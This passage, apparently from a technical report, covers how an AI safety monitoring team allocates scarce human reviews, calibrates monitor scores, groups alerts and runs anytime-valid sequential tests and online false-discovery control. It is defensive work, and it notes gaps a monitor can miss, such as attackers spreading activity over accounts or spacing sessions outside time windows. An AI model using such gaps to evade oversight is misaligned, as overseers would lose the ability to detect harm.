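A single ranking needs calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, 30% of the sessions that get a 0.3 turn out to be harmful. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several scores in a simulated company network using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. One method of combining alerts got 0.24 and another got 0.10. The confidence that two Gemini models stated in their verdicts got 0.25 and 0.18. Small models that Canale fine-tuned for the same job stated 90% confidence in every answer, so their confidence was useless for ranking.

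One overconfident monitor can crowd the others out of a shared list. If D gave 0.9 to every session it flagged and the other monitors' scores were realistic, D's cases could take all 20 places. D's best block yields 0.3 harmful sessions and later blocks yield fewer, so the team would find at most 1.2 a day instead of 8.3.

The team can calibrate a monitor by calculating, from its own review records, the share of sessions in each score range that were harmful. After 20 days of reviewing five of A's top cases a day, it would have 100 cases, about 60 of them harmful, and would know the true share to within about 10 percentage points. But it would learn nothing about the cases it never reviews.

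Tied scores are another problem. In Canale's simulation, hand-written detection rules gave most of their alerts the same score. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the rules found 51% of attacks if tied alerts were taken in order of arrival, but 43% if each group of ties had to be kept or dropped whole. Pramod and colleagues average several scores from the same model for each message, which can break some ties.

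Handing out reviews one at a time also depends on a monitor's yield falling as the team goes down its queue. The yield can rise instead if the highest scores go to something strange but harmless. Suppose a monitor's first five cases contain 0.2 harmful sessions and its next five contain 4.0. The team would never reach the second block because the first looks so poor, although reviewing both would find more harmful sessions than reviewing the second blocks from A and B. Calibration solves this by giving the strange sessions a lower probability, which moves them down the queue.

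The team has to rate severity on a scale where a harm rated 10 is ten times as bad as one rated 1. Park and colleagues say their formula measures expected benefit only if the impact and correctability ratings work this way, the probabilities are calibrated and the losses add up. Losses may not add up when two sessions belong to the same attacker, because finding one may be enough to stop both.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained deliberate errors, and a reviewer could check 144. They ranked the answers once by risk alone and once by the full formula, assuming that every review took the same effort. Nearly all of the top 144 answers in both rankings were wrong, but a fixed set of rules could correct 102 of those chosen by the full formula and only about 43 of those chosen by risk alone. The researchers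 had assigned a correctability and an impact to each type of error themselves, so the test shows how the formula performs when those values are already roughly known. Answers that overstated the scope of a claim were hard to correct, and in the run that the paper breaks down by error type, none of the 60 ranked in the top 144, so a team that always follows the formula's ranking can go for months without reviewing one kind of problem.

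### Quotas, pooled rankings and random checks

A team can protect itself against such failures by choosing a division of reviews that is expected to find somewhat less harm. The table compares four ways of dividing the 20 reviews, using the original figures without extra severity for C. The pooled rankings assume calibrated scores, and the last two rows treat all five cases in a block as equally likely to be harmful.

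| Division | Harmful sessions found a day | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas of five | 6.0 | One monitor taking all the reviews |
| Pooled ranking of sessions | At least 8.3 | Counting a session twice |
| Pooled ranking with at least one review for each monitor | About 7.9 | A silent monitor, or one with an unknown yield |
| Pooled ranking with one random check | About 8.0 | Harm that every monitor misses |

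A pooled ranking can do better than the best fixed division because the number of strong cases each monitor has can change from day to day. If A has 14 strong cases on Monday and B has 14 on Tuesday, the ranking can include all of them, whereas a quota of ten per monitor would miss four each day.

A fixed quota has the opposite problem on quiet days, when it makes the team review weak cases. *PixSim*, a 2026 simulator of instant-payment fraud with a limited number of analysts, compared a policy that raised alerts on a fixed share of recent payments with one that raised alerts on payments above a probability threshold. With a good scoring model, the fixed-share policy did worse on average in every scenario. Its loss share was 0.012 higher in the baseline scenario and 0.085 higher when analyst capacity was halved, partly because more alerts expired. These results come from simulated payments,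 but the same could happen to any team that has to fill an hourly or daily quota.

Double-counting can make a division look better than it is. The figures in the example add up to at least 10.4 harmful sessions, but the service has only 10 a day, so some sessions must appear in more than one queue. Suppose three of the harmful sessions in A's top ten are also in B's top ten. The team would then find only 5.3 different harmful sessions with the division that seemed to find 8.3. Using the three duplicate reviews on C's best cases instead would raise the total to only about 5.7. With equal quotas, the team would still find 6.0, as long as none of the three sessions was in the first five for both monitors. The team should therefore rank sessions rather than alerts. If it has to keep separate queues, it should credit each monitor only with the harmful sessions that the other queues would miss.

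A pooled ranking can also hide a broken monitor. If C stops producing alerts, the other monitors fill all 20 places and nobody notices. A minimum quota prevents this if the team reviews C's highest-scoring session each day, even when the score is below the alert threshold. In the example, C's top cases each have a 14% chance of being harmful. If C were working normally, 30 days without a harmful case would happen only about 1% of the time. For D, whose top cases have a 6% chance, the same result would happen 16% of the time, so the team would have to wait longer before concluding that D was broken.

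Minimum quotas are useful for new monitors too. A new monitor has no review history, so the team can't estimate its yield and may never assign it any reviews. One review a day would give the team 30 results after a month, enough to distinguish a yield of 50% from 10% but not 10% from 6%.

Random checks of all traffic find rare harm very slowly. If the team finds 8.3 of the 10 harmful sessions, 1.7 remain among about 99,980 others, and one random check a day would find one of them about every 160 years. Even if a new kind of harm affected 1% of all sessions, the team would need about ten months of daily checks to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. OpenAI includes a random sample in its layered review, but a sample of all traffic has to be far larger than one session a day to reveal much about rare harm. Checks drawn from the cases just below the cutoff work faster. If one harmful session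 a day falls among the next 100 in the ranking, a daily check there would find one about every 100 days. These checks also show whether the team has estimated the yields correctly.

### Red-team claims in the same queue

Red-team claims compete with monitor alerts for the same reviews, but they are hard to rank alongside individual sessions. An alert flags one session that may be harmful, while a red-team claim describes a weakness that may cause harm in many future sessions. Checking a claim may also take as long as several ordinary reviews.

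To compare the two, the team can estimate how much harm each review would find or prevent. In the earlier red-team example, the estimate was 0.6 harmful responses a day if similar requests make up one session in 50,000. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being correct, checking it takes as long as four reviews, and a fix would come 30 days later without the check. Checking the claim would then prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9 harmful responses on average, or 2.25 per review. Reviewing the cases in A's second block would find 0.3 per review, so the team should check the claim first.

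This result depends heavily on how common such requests are. If they made up one session in 375,000, the claim would be worth 0.3 per review, the same as A's cases. If they were rarer, A's cases would come first unless the red-team claim involved a more severe harm. The calculation also gives preventing a harmful response the same value as finding one that has already happened, which may undervalue prevention.

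Red-team claims often arrive together at the end of a round of testing. If each claim took as long as four reviews, five would use up a day's budget. The team could reserve time for them or combine claims that seem to involve the same weakness.

### Grouping alerts into cases

Teams that watch company networks for intruders also have too many alerts and too few analysts. One remedy is risk-based alerting, which ranks an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine or user account. Companies have reported large improvements from it, including an 80% reduction in alerts, but Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, found no systematic evaluation of it. They used eight sets of labelled alerts to test five reasons for ranking an alert higher. The table gives the average AUROC for each reason, using the time window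 they chose for the combined ranking.

| Reason for a higher rank | Time window | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The detection rule has a high severity level | None | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on the same machine or address | 1 minute | 0.81 |
| Different kinds of alert on the same machine or address | 1 hour | 0.87 |
| A rare kind of alert | 1 day | 0.48 |
| Alerts that don't recur at regular intervals | 1 day | 0.57 |
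| Weighted average of all five | Mixed | 0.92 |

The researchers tested the combined ranking on each dataset using weights averaged from the other seven. In one dataset, 51 of 1,819 alerts came from an attack. The top 10% of the combined ranking contained 50 of them, whereas ranking by severity level would have put only 7.7 there on average. The dataset covers 27 days, so the top 10% is about seven alerts a day, which a small team could handle.

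The best version uses the alerts both before and after an alert to rank it, which delays the ranking by half the time window. With only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity level alone. A team that reviews yesterday's sessions could therefore benefit far more than one that needs to stop an agent immediately.

There are other reasons for caution. Only one of the eight datasets contained normal activity from a real company. The researchers assumed that every alert takes the same time to review and did not test the rankings with analysts. In half of the datasets, at least 31% of the alerts were true, a much higher share than an AI monitoring team should expect. The 51 true alerts in the example above all came from one attack, so a team that found only seven or eight of them might still have discovered the attack.

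Canale counted attacks instead of alerts. The study simulated a company with 200 employees, 35 sources of log data and about 35 attacks a day. It grouped all alerts about one entity (a person, device or service) within 24 hours into a case that an analyst would open, and compared three ways of ranking the cases. The first used detection rules adjusted to ignore known harmless activity. The second, flat fusion, combined the signals about each entity into one risk score. A new signal of weight w changes the risk from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75. The third, graph fusion, also passed 40% of each signal's weight to entities linked to its source, so a suspicious event on a laptop would also raise its owner's risk score.

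| Ranking method | Attacks found with 10 cases a day | With 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted rules | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Flat fusion | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Graph fusion | 0.46 | 0.55 |

With ten cases a day, graph fusion found more than twice as many attacks as flat fusion, partly because attacks were so common in the simulation. Its ten cases covered 46% of about 35 attacks, or about 16, so some cases must have contained evidence of more than one attack. This would rarely happen if only 10 of 100,000 sessions were harmful.

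A separate comparison gives better evidence that the links themselves help. Canale removed only the links and allowed ten false alerts a day. The share of attacks found fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that left traces in several parts of the system, but only from 66% to 63% for attacks that stayed in one part.

The links also created more work. Graph fusion opened 4.3 cases for each attack it found, compared with 2.2 for flat fusion and 1.2 for the adjusted rules. Canale warns that at realistic attack rates, false cases would fill the team's day unless the team merged related cases, a step the study did not include.

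How the signals were weighted mattered even more. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, adding up the signals found 2% of attacks and the risk formula above found 10%. When Canale also reduced the weight of rules that fired often, the figure rose to 49%. This has a similar effect to using likelihood ratios, because a rule that fires hundreds of times a day must fire mostly on harmless activity. Uetz and colleagues found that rarity alone was a poor guide, but in several of their datasets the attack produced most or a large share of the alerts, so attack alerts were common.

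Canale also tried having a language model close alerts before analysts saw them. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks detected earlier. The results improved when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was at least 90% confident. With graph fusion and Gemini 4, this setup reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 attacks detected. In three new simulations, however, the model lost four attacks.

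Graph fusion found 97% of the attack types that existed when Canale adjusted the rules, but only 30% of those added later. A monitor's record on familiar harms may therefore be a poor guide to its yield on new ones, which gives a team that divides reviews by past yield another reason to keep some reviews outside the ranking. On a real set of login records, the methods found the attackers only once while keeping to 100 false alerts a day.

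For AI monitors, the most useful idea in the two studies is to combine evidence about the same account. Suppose one account in 10,000 is harmful, and three of an account's sessions each have a likelihood ratio of 20. Each session alone suggests a 0.2% chance that the account is harmful. If the sessions are independent evidence, together they suggest a 44% chance. The team would have to read three sessions instead of one, but the case would still be well worth reviewing. An attacker could keep the evidence from being combined by using several accounts, or by spacing out the sessions so that they fall outside the time window.

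The security studies combined many kinds of alert, but the team in the example has only four monitors. Several of them may react to the same suspicious text, so four alerts on one session may be little more evidence than one. Grouping by account also works badly when the model itself causes the harm. If a new version of an agent starts deleting files without being asked, the alerts may be spread over hundreds of accounts, with one alert each. The team would need to group them by model version and type of action to see that they have the same cause.

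## Evidence that can be checked at any time

A faulty new version of an agent could cause harm across hundreds of accounts without producing any session that ranks in the day's top 20. It would still raise the share of sessions that a monitor flags. To use that signal, the team has to judge whether a rise is too large to be chance, and judge again whenever new sessions arrive.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

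An ordinary significance test assumes that someone fixed the sample size before seeing any data. In the earlier example, running a 5% test on each day's new data gave a 79% chance of a false alarm within 30 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a team testing every day at this level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year.

Testing all the data collected so far slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. For a two-sided 5% test of an average, repeated after each new batch of equal size, the chance of a false alarm by the tenth look is about 19%, and it keeps rising after that. Suppose the team looks after 1,000 sessions, then 100,000, then 10 million, and so on. At each later look, sessions from earlier looks make up only 1% of the data, so it is almost a fresh test with its own 5% chance of a false alarm. If the looks continue forever,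 a false alarm is certain eventually.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this on streams of scores from a language model that judges other models' answers. The aim was to detect whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient. A rolling z-test, which repeatedly tests the most recent scores, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, raised them on 8% and 3% after calibration. But it detected a subtle move towards leniency in only 8% and 40% of streams, and it took about two and a half times as long as an e-process, the kind of test described next, to detect a synthetic shift.

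### Betting against the null hypothesis

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that something is wrong with the system. If nothing is wrong, the odds are fair or slightly unfavourable, so no strategy leaves the gambler with more than 1 unit on average. A gambler who turns 1 unit into 100 is either very lucky or right that something is wrong.

An e-value is the amount of money after such a bet. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is the gambler's running total. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) defines it as a non-negative process that starts at 1 and is valid at any stopping time. This means that its expected value is still at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only what has happened so far.

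For example, suppose a monitor normally flags 1% of sessions and the team wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. This flagging threshold is far looser than the 0.005% the team can afford for escalations. Nobody reviews these flags one by one, and the team only counts them. A flag is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so each flag multiplies the evidence by 2. An unflagged session has a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the expected factor is

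0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1,

which makes the bet fair. The table shows the evidence after the first 100 sessions.

| Flags in 100 sessions | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 8 | 101 |

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, gives the alert threshold. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

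1. Choose any deadline n, and let the gambler stop on reaching 1/α or at the deadline, whichever comes first.
2. By the definition of an e-process, the gambler's expected total at that moment is at most 1.
3. The total is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the gambler has reached the threshold. The expected total is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the threshold by the deadline.
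4. That probability is therefore at most α. Since α doesn't depend on n, the limit holds without any deadline.

With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the team checks after every session for years.

The null hypothesis can cover a range of flag rates. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the false-alarm limit to hold under every process that a model allows, which may include many distributions. The flag-rate bet meets this requirement for any rate up to 1%, because a lower rate makes the expected factor smaller than 1. The rate can also vary between sessions, as long as the chance of a flag, given everything that has already happened, never exceeds 1%.

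### How long detection takes

Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the average growth of the logarithm determines the speed of detection. At a true rate of 2%, it grows per session by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039.

The threshold of 100 has a logarithm of 4.605, so reaching it takes about 1,180 sessions on average, or 17 minutes of the service's traffic. In that time the monitor flags about 24 sessions, compared with the usual 12. The exact average is a little higher because the last flag usually carries the evidence past 100, but it can't exceed about 1,350 sessions.

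Detecting a doubling from 0.005% to 0.01%, the range of rates suitable for escalations, would also take about 24 flags, or 2.4 days at ten flags a day. A team that wants to notice changes in a stream should therefore count flags at a looser threshold than the one it uses to choose cases for review, if harm raises the flag rate by the same proportion at both thresholds.

The bet works less well if the rate rises to something other than 2%. At 1.5%, the evidence takes about 11,600 sessions to reach the threshold, and below about 1.44% it tends to shrink, so the team may never get an alert. The team can remedy this by splitting the starting unit between several bets. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* shows that a weighted mixture of its e-processes is also an e-process. If the team bets half the unit on a rate of 1.5% and half on 2%, either half must grow 200-fold, instead of 100-fold, to reach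 the threshold alone. Detecting a rise to 2% then takes about 1,350 sessions instead of 1,180, but detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 4,800 instead of 11,600.

A long quiet period causes a bigger delay. While the rate stays at 1%, the evidence shrinks, and after one ordinary day it would typically stand at about 10⁻¹³⁵. If the rate then doubled, the evidence would need another 81,000 sessions to recover and reach 100, which is about 19 hours. Farran avoids most of this delay by starting a new bet at every observation. The bet that starts at observation τ gets 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the starting unit, and these shares add up to 1. Nobody has to keep a record of each bet, because the total follows a simple rule:

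new total = factor for this observation × (old total + share of the new bet).

A bet that starts just after the first day gets about 10⁻¹⁰ of the unit, so it has to grow by a factor of 10¹². At a rate of 2%, that takes about 7,100 sessions, or 1.7 hours instead of 19. The share is even smaller for later changes. E-detectors avoid these shrinking shares, but they limit how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

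### Combining evidence from several monitors

The team has four monitors and may want to combine their evidence into one measure. It can average their e-values, and the result is still a valid e-value no matter how the monitors' errors overlap. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so if each expected value is at most 1, their average is too.

Multiplying e-values from different monitors can cause far too many false alarms. Suppose an e-value is 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0, so its expected value is 1. If another monitor always agrees with it, the product of the two e-values is 100 with a probability of 10%. A threshold of 100 should allow a false alarm at most 1% of the time, but here it would allow one 10% of the time. Multiplication is valid if the e-values are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the results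 that came before it. The flag-rate calculation can multiply e-values across sessions because it assumes that each session meets the second condition.

Averaging is slower when only one monitor has much evidence. If the other three have almost none, that monitor has to reach 400 before the average reaches 100, which takes about 1,530 sessions instead of 1,180. This is no slower than a Bonferroni correction, which would alert when any one monitor reached 400. Averaging loses more when the evidence is spread across monitors. If four independent monitors each have an e-value of 5, multiplying the e-values gives 625, while averaging them gives 5.

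If the team watches a running average, each monitor's next bet must also be fair given the past results of all four monitors, not only its own. If a flag from the input classifier made the output classifier more likely to flag the next session, the 1% limit might not hold for the average. Separate thresholds of 400 would still be valid if each bet is fair given that monitor's own record, because Ville's inequality then limits each monitor's chance of a false alarm to 1 in 400, and the four chances add up to at most 1%.

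### E-valuator and the problem of estimated odds

The same kind of evidence can build up within a single session. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, used it to stop agents that were heading for a wrong answer. A verifier, which is a model that scores an agent's work, gives a score after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. The evidence after step t is

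M = (probability of the scores so far in runs that fail) / (probability of the same scores in runs that succeed).

If the run is going to succeed, the expected value of M after the next step equals its current value. This is because averaging over successful runs multiplies each possible new ratio by the probability in its denominator. The two cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. M is therefore an e-process. If the run is going to fail, the logarithm of M grows on average at least as fast as that of any other e-process.

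But nobody knows the two probabilities in this ratio, so the researchers estimate it from past runs with known outcomes:

1. Split the past runs at random into two sets.
2. With one set, train a simple classifier for each step that predicts success from the scores so far. If it predicts success with probability g, and a share π of the runs succeeded, the estimated ratio is (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).
3. In the other set, record the highest ratio that each successful run reaches. Set the threshold from these values with a confidence rule similar to Gao's.

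They tested this on six datasets of mathematics and general questions with three agents, using 20% of each dataset for calibration. The table gives the results at a false-alarm limit of 40% for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
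| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The version with Ville's threshold also broke its limit on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratios probably caused this, because Ville's inequality holds only if the expected value of the evidence is at most 1.

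In the flag-rate example, a small error in the assumed normal rate can make false alarms much more likely. If the team believes the rate is 1% when it is really 1.2%, the expected factor per session is 1.002 instead of 1, and the expected evidence after 1,000 sessions is 7.5. The limit on the chance of ever reaching 100 rises from 1% to about 9%. If the normal rate is really 1.5%, a false alarm is certain. E-valuator avoids this problem by measuring how high its estimated ratio climbs in successful runs, so the threshold allows for errors in the estimate.

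Calibrating the verifier's probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Rejecting every run with a chance below 1% then rejects about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

E-valuator also saved some computing time by stopping bad runs early. On MATH, the agent used 84% of its original tokens but solved 49% of the problems instead of 57%. The other calibrated methods and the raw score needed more than 98% of the tokens to do as well.

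The researchers suggest using the method to detect unsafe runs, but they tested it only on detecting wrong answers. It would be harder to use when harm is rare, because the classifiers need examples of harmful sessions and the running example has only 10 of those a day. At a limit of 0.005%, with the researchers' split between error and confidence, setting the threshold would take about 271,000 harmless sessions, or nearly three days of traffic.

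### When a single threshold is enough

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the latest safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrated this threshold in two ways, one to limit the false-alarm rate on average and the other to limit it with high confidence. They tested the monitors on two models solving mathematics problems and on detecting harmful content in two sets of conversations and responses.

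On the mathematics problems, the single threshold with the high-confidence guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated version of E-valuator. E-valuator with Ville's threshold caught more at strict false-alarm limits, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits for the weaker of the two models. On harmful content, the single thresholds caught more than E-valuator in one dataset and less in the other.

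The single thresholds raised alarms earlier than E-valuator in every test, and on mathematics they raised them about halfway through the solution. This comparison may exaggerate E-valuator's delay because it counts only the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the run will look slower.

These results seem to conflict with the HotpotQA table, where a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The type of score may explain the difference. The HotpotQA verifier was a language model that wrote down a probability, and models often repeat a few round numbers, so many runs may have had tied scores. Ties would explain why the threshold produced false alarms on only 12% of successful runs when its limit was 40%. Schirmer and colleagues used probabilities that their models computed internally,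 which rarely tie.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test, since no threshold or e-process can recover information that the score doesn't contain. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the main model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, the share of failures caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

For sessions that end, a single calibrated threshold is the better starting point, especially when one bad step is enough to reveal the harm. It needs only harmless sessions for calibration, and less can go wrong. The team can also calibrate the threshold to limit missed harm instead of false alarms. A 10% limit on missed cases would need at least nine harmful sessions for calibration and would leave the number of false alarms uncontrolled. Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator can also limit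 missed harm if the null and alternative hypotheses are swapped.

E-valuator is worth the extra work when each score is weak but the sequence is informative, and when the team has enough labelled failures to learn from. A stream that never ends has no final highest score to record for calibration, so the team needs an e-process or a similar sequential test.

### Real data can break the guarantee

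Ville's inequality gives no limit on false alarms when the data don't fit the null hypothesis for reasons unrelated to harm. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor whose null hypothesis was that the scores in a stream are exchangeable. The monitor ranked each new score among the last 250 and bet that new scores would be unusually high. The scores came from a filter that corrected the forecasts of three time-series models as new data arrived. When the evidence reached 20, which corresponds to a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor made the filter adapt faster and partly reset what the filter had learned.

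With independent artificial scores, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real streams, including weather, electricity use and traffic, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, with 18 to 1,340 alarms per run. If the guarantee had applied, it would have raised alarms in at most about 7 of those 135 runs on average.

The 135 runs reuse the same five streams with different models, settings and random numbers, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 135 separate streams would be. The researchers called the streams clean because they had not added any errors, so some alarms may reflect real changes in the weather or traffic. But they also ran the whole system 60 times on artificial data with no change in it, and it raised between 33 and 42 false alarms each time.

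The alarms made the filter's errors much larger on the weather stream. During a difficult period, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the filter in its emergency mode. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that the researchers had to stop all six runs. Han and Qu traced this to the partial reset, since faster adaptation alone never caused it. An automatic response to an alarm therefore needs its own tests, including tests with repeated false alarms.

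*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of the alarms. Each forecast covers the next 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcome values, and one surprise affects 96 scores in a row. In a simulation that changed only this overlap, adding it increased the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee, as long as the system producing the scores wasn't learning at the same time.

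The filter's own learning was a separate cause of alarms in the artificial data without change. Its scores crept upwards while it was still estimating how noisy the data were, and a longer warm-up period removed every alarm. On the real streams, however, fixing this part of the filter made no difference, and all 45 runs still raised alarms. The filter could also hide a real change by adapting to it within 96 steps, while the errors of the original, unchanging model stayed high. This suggests comparing new data with a frozen reference.

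These experiments used forecasts, but AI monitors can produce the same kinds of dependence. A model-based reviewer that rereads the whole conversation after each message bases its scores on largely the same text. Keeping one score per session avoids that overlap. Sessions can also depend on one another. If an automated job starts seven similar sessions in a row and the monitor flags all of them, the flag-rate evidence rises by a factor of 128, enough to trigger an alert from a starting value of 1. The overall flag rate may still be 1%, but after the first flag the chance of another is much higher, so the bet is no longer fair. Counting each account at most once a day would reduce this problem.

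### Testing the rate of failure directly

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid the assumption of exchangeability by testing a different null hypothesis. They give each decision a loss z between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds a limit ε. Each decision multiplies the evidence by

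1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ sets the size of the bet and may depend only on past losses. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of z − ε is at most zero, so the expected factor is at most 1. The data can change in any way without breaking the guarantee, as long as the expected loss stays within the limit. The flag-rate example is a special case with ε = 0.01 and λ = 1/0.99, which gives the same factors of 2 and 0.98/0.99.

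Timans and colleagues choose λ from the average and variability of recent losses. When the recent average is below ε, they set λ to zero, so the evidence stays unchanged. This prevents much of the decline that made the fixed bet so slow after a quiet day. In tests on images, satellite photographs and ship engines, their method detected changes sooner than the other betting methods. Simply watching the average loss detected changes even sooner but raised false alarms.

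The guarantee applies to each decision threshold separately, so a team that tests many thresholds needs a further correction. The method also requires the true loss soon after each decision. For an AI monitor, finding the true loss usually takes a human review, and the team has only 20 reviews a day.

Even so, 20 reviews a day can reveal a drop in precision fairly quickly. With the best division of reviews in the earlier example, about 40% of reviewed sessions were harmful. Suppose that share falls to 20%. The team can bet against the null hypothesis that at most 60% of reviews find no harm, using 80% as the alternative. Each false alert multiplies the evidence by 4/3 and each true alert halves it, so the evidence reaches 100 after about 50 reviews, or two and a half days. This test can detect falling precision in the queue, but it doesn't measure harm that never reaches the queue.

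To estimate the failure rate across all traffic, a team could have a language model judge many sessions and use a few human reviews to correct the estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this kind in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose the model labels 3% of 10,000 sessions as failures. In 200 other sessions, the model also labels 3% as failures, but human reviewers find only 2%. The model's rate is one percentage point too high in the reviewed sessions, so the corrected estimate for all traffic is 3% − 1% = 2%. The test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the average includes all earlier results, a long period with few failures can delay the alarm.

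Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds however poor the model's judgements are. Although they describe it as assumption-free, it requires the sessions that people review to be independent random draws from that period's traffic. A team's escalations are the sessions that look most suspicious, so using them for the correction would make the whole service look far worse than it is. Even if all 20 daily reviews were chosen at random instead, they would include a harmful session only about once every 500 days. The method is therefore much better suited to common failures, such as wrong answers, than to rare harm.

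## Limiting the share of false alerts over a long run of tests

Red-team claims about common failures are easier to test than claims about rare harm in ordinary traffic, because the testers choose the prompts. But red-team claims arrive one at a time. If engineers start work on a fix as soon as the team accepts a claim, the team must judge each claim before seeing the next, without knowing how many more will come. Statisticians call this online testing. The usual aim is to keep the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alerts that are false, below a limit α throughout the run.

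Testing every claim at the same level doesn't limit the share of alerts that are false. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary company that runs 1,000 tests in a week at the 5% level and makes 80 discoveries. Of these, 50 are false, so five in eight discoveries are wrong even though each test kept to its 5% limit.

When all the results are available, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard method. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most α × (its position)/n, and raises alerts on that one and all smaller ones. An online method can't do this because the later p-values don't exist yet.

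### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine proposed the first online method, alpha-investing, which treats α as money. A test that finds nothing uses up some of the allowance, and a discovery earns some back. Ramdas and colleagues show that a version of the rule amounts to keeping

sum of αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) over tests without a discovery ≤ α × max(number of discoveries, 1),

where αⱼ is the level of test j. Suppose α is 0.1 and the team tests each claim at a level of 0.02. A test without a discovery costs 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, so the team can afford four of them. If it has also made two discoveries, the allowance is 0.2 and it can afford nine.

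Foster and Stine's original guarantee covers a different measure, the modified FDR, which is the expected number of false alerts divided by the expected number of alerts. The modified FDR and the FDR can differ widely. Suppose that in 90 of 100 quarters the team raises one alert, which is false, and in the other ten quarters it raises 91 alerts, all true. Of the 1,000 alerts, 90 are false, so the modified FDR is 9%. The FDR is 90%, because in 90% of quarters every alert is false.

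### LOND, LORD and SAFFRON

In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, Javanmard and Montanari (2015) proposed two rules that control the FDR itself. Both start from a fixed list of levels β₁, β₂, β₃, … that add up to α.

LOND stands for "levels based on number of discoveries". It tests claim t at the level βₜ × (earlier discoveries + 1), so each discovery raises every later level. LORD, or "levels based on recent discovery", returns to β₁ after each discovery and moves through the sequence again. Suppose βₜ falls in proportion to 1/t² and α is 0.1, so that β₁ is 0.061. If the only discovery so far came at test 99, LOND tests the 100th claim at a level of 0.000012, while LORD tests it at 0.061.

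A later version of LORD keeps the sum of all levels used so far within α times the number of discoveries. That sum includes tests of real problems, which can't produce false alerts. SAFFRON is meant to count only tests where nothing is wrong. The team doesn't know which those are, so the default version adds twice the test's level when the p-value is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If nothing is wrong and the p-value is exact, it falls above 0.5 half the time, so the amount added equals the level on average. If the problem is real, the p-value is rarely that high, so the test usually adds nothing.

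For example, LORD estimates 0.1 false alerts for 100 tests at a level of 0.001. SAFFRON estimates about 0.04 if 60 of the claims are true and the evidence for them is strong, but about 0.099 if only one claim is true. SAFFRON therefore helps a red team whose claims are often right, but does little for a monitor that almost always looks at harmless activity.

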